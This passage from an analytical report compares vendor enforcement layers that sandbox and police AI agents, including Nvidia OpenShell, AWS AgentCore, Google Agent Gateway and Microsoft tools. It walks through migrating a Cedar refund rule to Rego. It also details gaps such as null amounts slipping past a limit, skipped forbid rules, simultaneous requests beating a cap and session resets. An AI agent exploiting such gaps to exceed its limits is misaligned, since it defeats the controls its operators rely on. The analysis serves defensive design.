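However, competitors can use at least part of the same hardware. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, notes that security companies such as Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and Fortinet already build products on BlueField and DOCA. If these companies can inspect and block agents' traffic as well as Sentry does, customers can replace Sentry with their products without changing servers. The companies would still rely on Nvidia to keep DOCA's interfaces available and stable.

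Kerravala also mentions a danger of so many companies sharing one supplier's code. In 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which connects isolated programs to Nvidia's chips. The flaw let a program escape its container. Because so many AI systems rely on the toolkit, Kerravala considers such a flaw a risk to the whole industry. Widespread use of OpenShell or Sentry would create the same kind of shared exposure, although it would also give more people a reason to look for faults.

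### AWS: a checkpoint that AWS operates

AWS sells its enforcement layer as a hosted service. The policy feature of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore became generally available on 3 March 2026 in thirteen AWS regions, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A customer creates a policy engine, adds rules and attaches the engine to an AgentCore Gateway. Both the engine and the gateway run on AWS's machines.

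The engine denies by default, so if a retailer attached one and forgot to add rules, its agent could not use any tools. The mistake would interrupt service but would not cause an unwanted refund.

Customers can write rules in Cedar or describe them in English. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the service turns an English description into a Cedar rule and checks that the rule fits the tool. It also uses automated reasoning to look for rules that permit too much or too little, or that can never apply. These checks would help a manager who can't read Cedar, but they might not catch the error in AWS's refund example, because a limit just below $500 is also a sensible rule.

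AWS supports a second open-source language called Dogwood, whose rules can take earlier actions into account. If the retailer's agent makes five $120 refunds in one conversation, a rule that checks each request separately would allow all $600, because each refund is below John's limit. A Dogwood rule could keep a running total and refuse the fifth. It could also require approval before a payment or limit how often the agent repeats an action. These rules cover a single session, so limiting the total across all of John's conversations would need another control.

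A Dogwood rule can also use outside signals, such as a score from AWS's Guardrails service estimating how likely a message is to contain an attack. The rule always treats the same score the same way, but the score may be wrong. To run such a rule, another supplier would need to provide the session history and a comparable score, as well as an engine that can interpret Dogwood.

AWS sends decisions to CloudWatch, its monitoring service, where the customer can search them. The retailer can also copy the records elsewhere, so its auditor could still examine them after a change of supplier. But the gateway produces the records, so to find a refund missing from them, the retailer would have to compare the decision log with the payment system's list of refunds.

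Because Cedar's code is open, an auditor could also rerun the logged requests through a public copy of the engine with the same rules and compare the answers. A difference would reveal a fault or missing information. Matching answers would be reassuring about the logged requests, but they could not show that the log was complete.

AWS controls every update to the hosted service, so it can repair a fault for all customers at once, including those with no security staff. A retailer running OpenShell has more control but must install repairs itself, and if it neglects them, it may be less protected than an AWS customer.

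### Google: open foundations and a hosted gateway

Google announced Agent Compute Engine, a hosted service for running agents, on 22 October 2026. *Agent Compute Engine deep dive* (Venkatapathy and Jnagal, 2026) presents it as a new kind of computing infrastructure for very large numbers of agents. The service separates each agent into a "brain", the orchestrator that calls the model and stays outside the sandbox, and "hands", the sandbox where the agent's code and commands run.

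Google Cloud's Agent Compute Engine gives each session its own microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, according to Le Fil IA's *Google Cloud lance Agent Compute Engine* (2026), an AI-written French news report. An agent can have full administrator rights inside its microVM and still have no direct access to the server beneath. Ordinary containers share the server's kernel, so one kernel flaw can expose them all. OpenShell customers can get similar separation by choosing virtual machines, while Google includes it in the service.

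Google also keeps passwords and access tokens out of the sandbox. Its Agent Gateway adds them to requests after they leave the sandbox, according to a second AI-written report, Le Fil IA's *Google présente Agent Compute Engine pour exécuter des agents IA* (2026). The separation also lets Google link each tool call to the computing activity it caused. If the retailer's agent reported only looking up an order, an investigator could check that against what the sandbox had done.

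The keys for signing attestations stay in Titanium, Google's security hardware, outside the microVM. Otherwise, an agent with administrator rights might steal a key and sign a false statement about its own software. This protects the attestations from the agent, but Google supplies the hardware, holds the keys and runs the service that the attestations describe, so a customer who doubts Google would need additional assurance.

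When Google announced the service, customers could not yet use it. EconoTimes' *Google Cloud Plans Preview of Isolated Agent Compute Engine* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini work agent already ran on it, but that Google had given no firm date or price for a customer preview.

Agent Gateway also has uses beyond Agent Compute Engine. Google's *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a training exercise, describes it as the entry and exit point for an agent's network traffic. It can enforce rules on connections to tools and other agents, according to Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM*. The customer has to switch it on. Without it, agents can connect directly to Google Cloud's services, according to Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security*.

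The same Google Cloud document describes how the system ties an agent's credentials to the environment where it is meant to run, so a thief who copied a token couldn't use it elsewhere. This is valuable protection, but it also means that the retailer can't copy its agents' credentials to another cloud and would have to issue new ones, whether or not it could keep its rules.

A customer using Agent Gateway manages much of its enforcement through Google Cloud. Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to VPC network* lists the permissions an administrator needs for one setup, including those to create the gateway, deploy its authorization rules, keep a register of allowed destinations and read the audit logs. The customer sets the rules and can read the logs, while Google runs the services that apply the rules and store the logs.

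Other security companies can take part in these decisions. Google Cloud gives the example of Silverfort, whose product connects to Agent Gateway and can approve or refuse each request. The retailer could use Silverfort without replacing Google's gateway. If Silverfort also worked with the retailer's next cloud, the retailer might keep some of the rules when it moved, but the connection to the gateway would need rebuilding.

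Google has been more willing to hand over the underlying software. On 5 November it announced that it was donating three open-source projects to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body that also hosts Kubernetes. *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (Bradstock, 2026) lists them as Agent Substrate, gVisor and OpenRL. Agent Substrate provides infrastructure for running agents on Kubernetes. It had reached version 1.0 and was generally available on Google's own Kubernetes service. gVisor isolates programs from the server's kernel.

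InfoQ's *Google Donates Agent Substrate and gVisor to the CNCF* (2026) describes the result of the donation as vendor-neutral governance. The CNCF has accepted the projects at its entry level, called "Sandbox", a name that has nothing to do with isolation. The donation makes it easier for other companies to build on the two projects. It does not include Agent Gateway, so a customer who moves to another host for Agent Substrate still needs another way to check its tool calls.

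Bain's *Google Cloud Next 2026* argues that Google's wider strategy shows the same division, keeping models and partners open while centralising governance, identity and monitoring. Gartner's *From AI Tools to Agentic Systems* finds that such consolidation leaves customers with fewer separate tools to manage and can speed up deployment, but requires them to assess the platform as a whole. A company could no longer choose its identity system, for example, without considering how that choice would affect its gateway and logs.

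Google is also extending the platform into office work. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) presents Agent Gateway together with tools that connect agents to Google Workspace, Google's email and document software. A customer that uses all of them gets one set of security controls but will have more connections to rebuild if it leaves.

### Microsoft: identity first

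Microsoft builds on the systems companies already use to manage staff accounts. Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own identity in Microsoft's directory, which determines whether the agent can get a token for a particular service. Agent 365 lets administrators see and manage their agents in one place. Microsoft runs both as hosted services.

Entra's identity check could keep the retailer's agent out of the refund system, but a token for that system doesn't normally depend on whether the agent will later ask for $120 or $620. The refund system, or a gateway in front of it, still has to enforce John's limit.

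Microsoft also publishes the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of controls that developers can run with their own agents. Another Microsoft product, the Microsoft eXecution Container, translates a policy on files, networks and the user interface into instructions for the sandboxes of Windows, Linux and macOS. OpenShell's file and process controls rely on Linux, so Windows and Mac users need a Linux container or virtual machine to run it. Microsoft's approach could let a company write one policy instead of three, but the maker of each operating system would still control the sandbox that enforces it.

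### The six powers compared

| Power | Nvidia OpenShell | Nvidia Sentry | AWS AgentCore | Google agent platform | Microsoft agent platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rules | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Run the engine | Customer or its chosen host | Operator of the server | AWS | Google | Microsoft; the customer for the open toolkit |
| Change its code | Anyone, in their own copy | Nvidia for its own components | AWS; anyone can adapt Cedar and Dogwood | Google; anyone can adapt Agent Substrate and gVisor | Microsoft; anyone can adapt the open toolkit |
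| Vouch for it | Customer or auditor, by inspecting the code | Nvidia, through its hardware and signed releases | AWS | Google, with keys in its own hardware | Microsoft; the customer or an auditor for the open toolkit |
| Hold its logs | Customer or its chosen host | Operator, on the DPU and in connected systems | AWS stores them; the customer can read and copy them | Google stores them; the customer can read them | Microsoft for hosted services; the customer for the open toolkit |
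| Withdraw it | Nvidia can end updates, but existing copies still work | Nvidia can end updates and support | AWS | Google | Microsoft; existing copies of the open toolkit still work |

Every vendor lets customers write the rules, so the platforms differ little on this point. Who runs the engine has wider effects, because a vendor that runs it also decides when to update the code, produces the first copy of the logs and can end the service. Running OpenShell gives the customer all of these powers. The retailer may therefore want an outsider to hold a copy of the logs in this case too, if it needs to prove its honesty to someone else, such as a regulator.

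A company can also mix the platforms. The retailer could run its agent in OpenShell and send the agent's refund requests through AWS's AgentCore gateway. OpenShell would limit which files and network connections the agent could use, while AgentCore would check John's identity and the refund amount. The retailer would have to maintain two sets of rules, but a mistake in one would not necessarily make the other fail, and the retailer could replace AWS and keep its OpenShell rules.

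Sentry is harder to classify because who controls it depends on where it runs. A bank with its own Nvidia servers could operate Sentry and keep all its records. If the bank rented similar servers, the cloud company might operate Sentry and keep the records instead. Buying Sentry therefore doesn't guarantee a customer either power, and the contract would need to say who has each.

### Who has adopted what

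Nvidia has the longest public list of adopters. On 1 December 2026, it announced that ten US companies and research groups had adopted OpenShell: CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM, Nous Research, Palantir, Perplexity, Rockwell Automation, ServiceNow and Skild AI. The adopters were at different stages. On the same day, Delgado (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* that OpenShell "is coming to" Perplexity's Portable Computer and ServiceNow's Arc desktop agent.

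Other software companies are building OpenShell into products their customers already use. GamesBeat's *Enterprise software companies partner to use Nvidia Agent Toolkit* reports that SAP is embedding it in a system for business agents and that Red Hat is adding it to its AI platform. Red Hat also contributes code to the project. These integrations could spread OpenShell to companies that never chose it. They also give SAP and Red Hat a reason to maintain the software if Nvidia loses interest.

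凤凰网's *英伟达发布OpenShell参考架构，称可毫秒级阻止AI智能体越权* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, lists partners for the reference architecture that combines OpenShell with Sentry. They include the model makers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the security companies Microsoft and CrowdStrike. Google and Microsoft are thus working with Nvidia while selling their own enforcement layers, but the partnership doesn't mean that either company uses Sentry to control its agents.

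The evidence for the cloud platforms shows availability more than use. AWS has offered its policy service in thirteen regions since March, but that doesn't show how many customers have attached it to a working agent. Google uses Agent Compute Engine for its own agents, which is a more demanding test than a demonstration. But Google's engineers, unlike outside customers, can fix the service directly when something goes wrong.

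The number of companies that have adopted OpenShell is a weak measure of dependence, because one may be testing it on a few laptops while another puts every agent in the company behind it. To estimate lock-in, a buyer would need to know how many agents rely on the layer, how many rules they use and how many of those rules another product could enforce.

### Open standard or Nvidia product

Two days after Nvidia's announcement, Ashley asked in an analysis for Futurum whether OpenShell would become an open standard or remain a product launch. Ashley argued that Linux, Kubernetes and the monitoring system OpenTelemetry succeeded partly because competing companies could adopt them without negotiating a licence. Companies can adopt OpenShell on the same basis. Existing coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can also run inside it without changes, so customers don't have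 to choose Nvidia's models to use it.

Ashley saw this breadth as a source of power for Nvidia, arguing that if companies adopt OpenShell widely, Nvidia will control the boundary around agents that use its competitors' models. But a company running its own copy of OpenShell writes the rules, operates the engine and can change the code, so Nvidia has no direct control over that boundary. Nvidia could still influence customers by deciding which features enter the main version. It has much more control over Sentry, because customers can't run it on another maker's hardware.

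The analysis also identified two missing pieces of evidence: independent security audits and working deployments in regulated industries. The companies on Nvidia's December list may eventually provide the deployments, but a name on the list isn't evidence of one, and adoption by a well-known company doesn't replace an audit. Ashley warned that if OpenShell remained at the quality of a developer preview, someone else might copy the code and turn it into the standard. Futurum disclosed that it works with many technology companies, so its enthusiasm for Nvidia's design deserves some caution, but these warnings run against a vendor's interest.

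Cloud companies were already closer to Nvidia's approach than the analysis suggested. It listed vendors moving their controls outside the agent as something to watch for, but AWS had made such a service generally available fifteen days earlier. The two products protect different things, so neither makes the other unnecessary. AWS's gateway can check the details of a tool call, while OpenShell can also limit the files and programs an agent uses before it makes any call.

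Because OpenShell's code is open, a customer can keep using it after Nvidia leaves, and SAP, ServiceNow and Red Hat make that more likely by building it into their products. An open standard would let the customer replace OpenShell with a separately written engine and keep its rules, but other companies would have to write engines that apply those rules in the same way. For now, the case for calling OpenShell an open-source product is stronger than the case for calling it an open standard.

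### From design to experience

Vendors' documents are good evidence of what a product should do and who is meant to operate it, but they can become outdated quickly. Ashley's March account lists a policy engine and a "privacy router", which decides where an agent's model requests go, among OpenShell's main components. An earlier version of Nvidia's *How OpenShell Works* also uses these names. By October, Nvidia was describing the software as a gateway, supervisor, sandbox and policy prover. Most of the earlier functions remained, but a buyer comparing the two descriptions might think Nvidia had replaced the whole product.

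Nvidia also described OpenShell in 2026 as "in early preview". Customers who tried it then may have met faults that Nvidia has since fixed, and later customers may find new ones. Customers can't tell from a technical document how long a fix takes to reach them or how much work each update causes.

The same problem affects the cloud services. AWS's documents explain how a customer attaches a policy engine, but not what a service desk does when a new rule blocks every refund. Staff might correct the rule or bypass the gateway. Only customers' records and direct tests can show which response is common.

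Nvidia says Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation. A retailer would also want to know how often Sentry isolates an agent that has committed no violation, and how long customers then wait for refunds.

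## A worked transfer: moving one rule, its identities and its logs to another vendor

Suppose the retailer allows its refund team to have the agent issue refunds under $200. It enforces this rule with AWS's AgentCore and wants to enforce it on its own servers instead, using Open Policy Agent (OPA), the open-source engine that OpenShell uses. Translating the rule's logic from Cedar, AgentCore's rule language, into Rego, OPA's language, takes a few minutes. But the rule also depends on AWS's names for users and tools, the retailer's login system and the decision log, and these take more work to move.

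### The rule in Cedar

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:...:gateway/refunds"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-team" &&
  context.input.amount < 200
};
```

The word `permit` means this rule can allow a request but never block one. The `principal` line covers anyone who logged in through OAuth, a common standard for access tokens. The `action` line names the refund tool, and the `resource` line names the gateway by its Amazon Resource Name (ARN), an address that exists only within AWS.

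The lines after `when` require that the user's login token include a role, that the role be "refund-team", and that the amount be below 200. AWS's *Common policy patterns* checks roles in the same way. It gives a different method for callers who log in through AWS's own access system, IAM. Their identities have no role tags, so the rule has to match the caller's ARN instead. A retailer that chose this method would have another AWS name to replace when it changed vendors.

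The tool's name must also be exact. AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* requires three underscores in it, although some of AWS's other examples have two. AgentCore checks each rule against the gateway's list of tools, so it should reject a misspelt name before the rule takes effect.

### The same rule in Rego

```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.tool == "issue_refund"
  input.user.role == "refund-team"
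  input.amount < 200
}
```

The `package` line gives the rule an address, which the gateway uses to query OPA for a decision. The `default` line makes the answer false unless something else in the file makes it true. The `allow` rule makes it true only if all three conditions in its braces hold: the agent is calling the refund tool, the user belongs to the refund team, and the amount is below 200.

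OPA has no built-in concept of a user, a tool or a refund. The retailer decides what goes into `input`, the data its gateway sends to OPA. Even `allow` is a name the retailer chose. If the retailer left out the `default` line, OPA would return no answer for a request that failed the conditions, and the gateway would need its own instruction to treat a missing answer as a refusal. Cedar, by contrast, always returns either allow or deny.

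| Part of the rule | In AgentCore | In OPA | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Amount below 200 | Amount below 200 | Yes |
| Team | Role tag from the login token | Field supplied by the retailer's gateway | Yes, if the retailer keeps its login system |
| Tool | AWS's combined name for target and tool | Any name the retailer chooses | Needs renaming |
| Gateway | ARN | Not needed if OPA serves one gateway | No |
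| Refusal by default | Built in | One line of code | Needs writing |

### How AgentCore ties rules to AWS's names

Cedar lets developers define their own types of users and resources, but AgentCore doesn't. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AWS generates a schema (a list of valid names and data types) from the gateway's tools, and customers can't add new types or refer to any outside the AgentCore namespace. The same document says a rule's context is limited to the tool's input, although AWS's *Policy authoring guide* includes rules that read the current time.

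The retailer therefore can't give the engine a list of refund-team members or a copy of its order records. Team membership has to be in the login token, and facts about the order have to be in the tool call, which the language model writes. A rule against refunding more than the customer paid would depend on the model entering the original price correctly. With OPA, the retailer could supply that price from its own database, so moving to OPA would make this rule safer.

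Moving in the other direction could be harder. According to AWS's *Limitations*, rules can't use regular expressions, which match complex patterns in text, and each rule can be at most 10 kilobytes. Rego can express many rules that Cedar can't, so a retailer that made full use of Rego might be unable to bring some of its rules back to AgentCore.

The retailer would have to rename parts of its rule even if it stayed with Cedar. Stacklok's ToolHive software also uses Cedar, but it treats "call_tool" as the action and the tool as the resource. The amount in the refund rule would change from `context.input.amount` to `resource.arg_amount`. The retailer's Rego rule would also need new field names to work with the gateway described in Affinidi's *OPA policy input reference*. That gateway supplies one set of fields to rules about tools and another to rules about general traffic.

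A retailer can limit this work by keeping the vendor's names in one place. If its own gateway first converted each request into a fixed set of fields, such as "user role", "tool" and "amount", the retailer could later change gateways by rewriting that conversion instead of editing every rule. This isn't possible for rules that AgentCore runs itself, because AgentCore generates the names they use.

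### Requests that could get different answers

Both versions give the same answer to an ordinary refund request, but they can differ when the amount is empty or has the wrong type. The answers below are for a request from a member of the refund team and follow from the documented behaviour of the two languages.

| Amount in the request | Cedar in AgentCore | The Rego rule above |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | Allow | Allow |
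| 200 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Missing | Refuse | Refuse |
| "50", sent as text | Refuse | Refuse |
| Null, meaning deliberately empty | Refuse | Allow |
| Minus 50 | Allow | Allow |

The most serious difference is in how the two languages handle a null amount. Rego can compare values of different types by ranking the types, and both OPA and Microsoft's *regorus 0.9.1*, an open-source Rego interpreter, rank null below every number. A null amount therefore counts as "under 200". If the refund tool treats an empty amount as an instruction to refund the whole order, the agent could pay back $900 under a rule meant to stop at $200. Cedar has no null value, so a null amount can't satisfy the Cedar condition.

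Adding the line `is_number(input.amount)` to the Rego rule closes this gap, but a translator has to know to add it, because nothing in the Cedar version corresponds to it. OPA's checker might not catch the omission. It reports comparisons between mismatched types when both types are available, but Open Policy Agent's *rego_type_error* explains that the types of data in a request aren't available to it unless someone provides a schema.

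A number sent as text can make a translated rule refuse a valid request or allow an invalid one. Rego ranks any text above any number, so the text "50" fails a test for amounts under 200, which is inconvenient but safe. Another AWS example rule gives a discount on orders of at least 50 items. In a direct Rego translation, the text "3" would rank above 50, so a customer ordering three items would get the discount.

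The rule allows a refund of minus $50 in both languages, because minus 50 is below 200. The original rule has this fault, and a faithful translation keeps it. A company that tested only whether its old and new engines agreed would not find it.

Missing data is also a risk for rules that block requests. Cedar's engine skips any rule that hits an error, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). Skipping a `permit` rule is safe because the request then needs some other permission, but skipping a `forbid` rule removes a block. Cedar's validator can catch many of these errors in advance by requiring rules to check that an optional field exists before reading it. But if a rule blocks refunds on orders older than 90 days and the order date is missing, the rule's author still has to decide whether to allow the refund.

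The two languages also combine rules differently. Suppose the retailer suspends John with a Cedar `forbid` rule, which overrides any `permit` rules colleagues add later. In Rego, any one matching `allow` rule is enough to permit a request, and a new rule named `deny` does nothing until someone adds `not deny` to the final decision. If the translator instead writes one rule that sets `allow` to true and another that sets it to false, a request from John can match both. Open Policy Agent then returns an error, and the gateway's error handling determines what happens to the refund.

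The retailer also has to choose a number type for the refund amount. AWS's tutorial uses whole dollars, so the agent can't request $149.50. If the retailer changes the tool to accept fractions, AgentCore treats the amount as a Cedar decimal, which is limited to four decimal places and has its own comparison function. In a test on the personal website chaosreload, AWS's rule generator produced `lessThan(decimal("1000.0"))` for a similar limit. Counting refunds in cents, with a limit of 20,000, avoids both problems and works the same way in either language.

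### Rules that depend on earlier actions

A limit on total refunds per conversation would be harder to move than the $200 rule, because it needs Dogwood and a record of the agent's earlier actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS intends its published Dogwood interpreter only for exploring and testing. A company running Dogwood elsewhere would need to build its own event log with trustworthy timestamps, durable storage and strict separation between customers. AWS was also not yet accepting outside contributions to the language.

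The history rules depend on other AWS components too. AWS's *Temporal policies* requires the caller to send a session number in an AWS-specific header, and an AWS access token must accompany the request at every step. The gateway and its targets must be in the same AWS account and region. If a request passes through equipment the retailer runs, the retailer must write code to forward the token.

OPA doesn't keep this history either, so the retailer would have to store the running total and supply it with each request. InfoQ describes a problem with totals that count only completed transfers. Under a $5,000 cap, an agent could request three $2,000 transfers at once, and all three would go through because none had finished when the engine checked the others. Counting requests instead would stop the third. A translated rule that looked correct when requests arrived one at a time could still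 fail when they arrive together.

The move could also close a gap in AWS's version, where the caller can restart the count by sending a new session number. If the retailer kept a total for each employee, the count would continue from one session to the next.

### What published comparisons show

The most detailed comparison of Cedar and Rego is by Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), all 15 of whom did the work while at AWS. In *Cedar*, they tested both languages and OpenFGA, an open-source system that decides access from relationships such as who owns a folder.

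The benchmark covered three applications, with access rules for each written in Cedar, OpenFGA and Rego. Two resembled Google Drive and GitHub, and the third was a small app for sharing to-do lists. Each data point came from 200 random sets of users and resources, with 500 requests sent to each set. The timings covered only the decision itself, with all data already in memory. By median time, Cedar was about 29 to 35 times as fast as OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego.

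The tests suited Cedar because all three applications needed nested groups, where a member of one team automatically belongs to a larger one. Cedar and OpenFGA have built-in support for this, while a Rego author has to write it into the policy. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego scales much better if the application works out the group memberships beforehand. The refund rule doesn't involve nested groups. Even when Rego slowed down in the Google Drive test, its median time was 676 millionths of a second. An agent spends far longer waiting for its language model, so speed gives this retailer little reason to prefer Cedar or Rego.

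Automated analysis is a stronger argument for Cedar. AWS's tools can convert two versions of a policy into mathematical formulas and either prove that they allow exactly the same requests or produce a request that they treat differently. This took an average of 75 milliseconds on the three applications. The researchers considered an equivalent tool for Rego difficult to build, because no program can decide in every case whether two sets of rules in Rego's underlying logic are equivalent. That limit is a mathematical result, so it doesn't depend on who ran the tests. It applies to Rego as a whole, though, and a tool can still analyze a restricted set of rules. Nvidia's policy prover does something similar for OpenShell.

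Cedar customers can lose this protection without leaving AWS. According to InfoQ, the analysis tools don't support Dogwood's history conditions, so a customer who adds a running total to a policy set can no longer formally analyze that set.

Cutler and colleagues also provide some evidence on translation. They found most of the Rego versions straightforward to write, except for the nested groups. For the GitHub example, they simplified the Cedar version to allow only one owner per repository, while OpenFGA's version allowed several. Small changes like this are easy to overlook when a company has hundreds of rules.

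To make sure the translations matched, the researchers checked that all the engines gave the same answer to every random request. A retailer could use the same method but would need to add faulty requests. The study's random requests all had valid data, and requests like those would have missed the null amount.

### Writing the rules again from English

Newer research focuses on generating policies from plain English. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) turns English requirements into Rego, and notes that the managers and auditors who understand a requirement best often can't write policy code. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) also produces Rego. It compares prompting a language model once with taking the same model through several steps and checks. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses a verifier to guide the writing of Cedar policies.

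None of these projects translates Cedar into Rego, but a retailer could use their approach to avoid translation. It would keep a precise English version of each rule and generate new code from it for each engine. The English version would have to specify what the old code left open, such as what to do with an empty amount.

The model would also need the new vendor's names for things such as refunds and users. *RAISE* (2026) gives its language model a schema with each English requirement, because the requirement alone doesn't include the names used in the target system. As models do more of the writing, checking the result will probably make up more of the cost of moving.

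### Tool calls and identities

The refund tool should be easier to move than the rule. AgentCore reads tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic created MCP in 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. If the new gateway supports MCP, the tool can keep its description and inputs.

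The MCP version of July 2026 requires each tool call to include the tool's name in a header, according to InfoQ. This lets ordinary network equipment identify which tool an agent is calling without reading the whole message. The refund amount is still in the message, so the gateway has to read the message to enforce the $200 limit.

Moving identities means moving the employee's role and, separately, the agent's own credentials. The employee's role comes from a login token. If the retailer issues these tokens through its own login system, it can configure the new gateway to accept tokens from that system and keep the role "refund-team". The agent's credentials depend more on the vendor. AWS issues its access tokens for use within AWS, and Google ties an agent's credentials to the environment where it runs.

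SPIFFE, a CNCF standard, is a more portable way to identify software. Each program gets a name, such as `spiffe://retailer.example/refund-agent`, and a short-lived certificate or token that proves it. SPIFFE has held the CNCF's highest maturity level since 2022, and Google bases its agent identities on it. A retailer that ran its own SPIFFE system could keep the agent's name after a move. The new vendor would still have to trust the retailer's system, and someone would have to give that name permission to use the refund tool.

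### Authorization requests, logs and attestation

AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines the request that a gateway sends to a policy engine. The request contains a subject, an action, a resource and optional context, and the engine returns a decision. The foundation approved version 1.0 in January 2026. If both the gateway and the engine support it, a company can replace either one without rebuilding the connection. The standard doesn't translate the rules, and terms such as "role" and "amount" still have to mean the same thing in both systems.

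AgentCore connects its gateway to its own policy engine, but customers can insert another check. Nirmata (2026), which sells policy software, describes sending AgentCore's tool calls through its own product this way. The retailer could do the same with OPA, replacing the engine first and the gateway later.

Two standards cover different parts of the logs. OpenTelemetry, another CNCF project, lets programs record each step of a request in a common format. Its conventions for AI agents were still under development in early 2026. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which the Linux Foundation has hosted since 2024, gives common names to security events such as logins and blocked connections. AWS uses OCSF in Security Lake, its storage service for security records.

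Neither standard makes AgentCore's old records understandable on their own. AWS can record the steps of a policy decision in CloudWatch, but several of the fields have names beginning with `aws.agentcore.policy`. Cedar's engine also reports which rules determined a decision. An auditor who later asks why the agent paid a $180 refund would need the record, the version of the rule in force that day and a list of what AWS's names referred to. The retailer should export all three before it closes its account.

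Other software may depend on the form of a refusal. Jinno (2025), in *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent*, tested a $2,000 refund against a $1,000 limit. AgentCore blocked it and returned a message saying that no rule had determined the decision. If the retailer's service desk used software that looked for this message and passed the case to a manager, that software would also have to recognise OPA's refusals.

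Attestation is harder to move because it depends on hardware. The Internet Engineering Task Force published a common architecture for it in 2023. It separates the machine that produces evidence from the party that checks it, so a customer doesn't have to rely on the hardware maker to do the checking. But Nvidia's hardware and Google's still sign evidence with different keys. A retailer that accepted refunds only from an approved version of its agent would need to record new approved measurements and decide whether to trust the new manufacturer.

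The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working on the gaps between these standards. In February 2026 it started an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. NIST's work could encourage vendors to support the same standards, but private companies generally don't have to follow its guidance.

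### What a real move would cost

Moving a single rule can show the retailer which parts of its enforcement layer depend on the vendor and what it would have to pay for if it left. The retailer can't estimate the total cost from one rule, because the hard rules may take most of the time and a company may have few or many of them. Only records from companies that have moved could show how long the work took, how many refunds went wrong and whether auditors accepted the new system quickly.

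| Cost | Work for the retailer | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting rules | Replace AWS's names, add type checks and rebuild running totals | A precise English version of every rule |
| Reconnecting identities | Make the new gateway trust the login system and give agents new credentials | Control of its own login system |
| Retesting | Repeat old requests and add empty, negative and simultaneous ones | A complete copy of past requests and decisions |
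| Recertifying | Have auditors and business partners review the new engine | An independent audit of the engine |
| Parallel running | Pay for both systems and investigate every disagreement | A way to test rules without enforcing them |
| Preserving records | Store old logs together with the rules and names they refer to | Regular exports while the service is running |
| Operating the engine | Install updates and respond when the engine fails | A hosted OPA service, at the price of a new dependency |

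While the two systems run in parallel, the retailer should let AgentCore decide whether to issue each refund and send OPA only a copy of the request. If both systems passed requests to the refund tool, customers could be refunded twice. AgentCore has a log-only mode that records what a rule would have decided without enforcing it. This helps a company moving to AWS, but a company leaving AWS would need a similar arrangement for its new engine.

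Some of this work barely depends on the number of rules. Whether the retailer has ten rules or a thousand, it must reconnect its login system and its auditors must learn a new engine. To estimate the rest, it could move about ten rules as a trial and record the hours spent on each. The sample should include a rule that keeps a running total and one that reads an optional field, because testing only simple limits like the $200 rule would make the estimate too low.

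## Historical cases: four earlier contests over shared infrastructure and security layers

The retailer can use a trial with ten rules to estimate what it would cost to leave its vendor today, but the trial can't show how a vendor behaves once thousands of companies depend on its software. Some earlier contests over shared infrastructure have run long enough to provide evidence on that.

*The Art of Standards Wars* (Shapiro and Varian, 1999) describes how incompatible technologies compete to dominate a market, as the VHS and Betamax video formats did in the 1980s. It lists seven assets that help a company win: an installed base of users, intellectual property rights, an ability to innovate, an early start, manufacturing ability, strength in complements, and a good reputation. An installed base helps because existing users face switching costs. For an enforcement layer, the main complement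 is computing power. Reputation helps because customers avoid a technology they think will lose.

Customers also adopt a new technology more readily if it works with what they already own. Shapiro and Varian call a contest a "rival evolution" when both contenders offer this compatibility.

Some contests end in compromise. Shapiro and Varian note that in 1997 3Com was fighting Rockwell and Lucent over the design of 56k modems. The companies settled on a common standard that December, and one estimate had the agreement tripling the market. In other cases one party is powerful enough to decide for everyone, as happened in different ways with Linux, Secure Boot and Windows.

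### Container orchestration: Kubernetes, Swarm and Mesos

A container packages a program with the files it needs, so that it runs unchanged on different machines. Companies with many containers use a container orchestrator to decide which machine runs each one and to restart those that fail. (It has nothing to do with the orchestrator that calls an agent's tools.)

Google released its orchestrator, Kubernetes, as open-source software in 2014, according to SiliconANGLE's *In competitive compromise, Docker adds support for Google's Kubernetes* (2017). Docker, the company whose software had made containers popular, launched Swarm in 2015 to compete with it, according to the software company Dynatrace. A third system, Mesos, was older than both. It belonged to the non-profit Apache Software Foundation, and the company Mesosphere sold products based on it.

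Customers could run all three on their own machines, write their own settings and keep their own logs. The systems differed in who controlled the official code and the name. Docker controlled both for Swarm, and Google controlled both for Kubernetes until 2015, when it gave the project to the newly founded CNCF. Competitors could then build businesses on Kubernetes with less fear that Google would change the terms.

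Most companies that used containers already had Docker's software. Docker used this advantage by building Swarm into version 1.12 and making it the default orchestrator, according to ServeTheHome (2017). The same article praised Swarm as a choice for simple systems that a customer wanted to set up in minutes.

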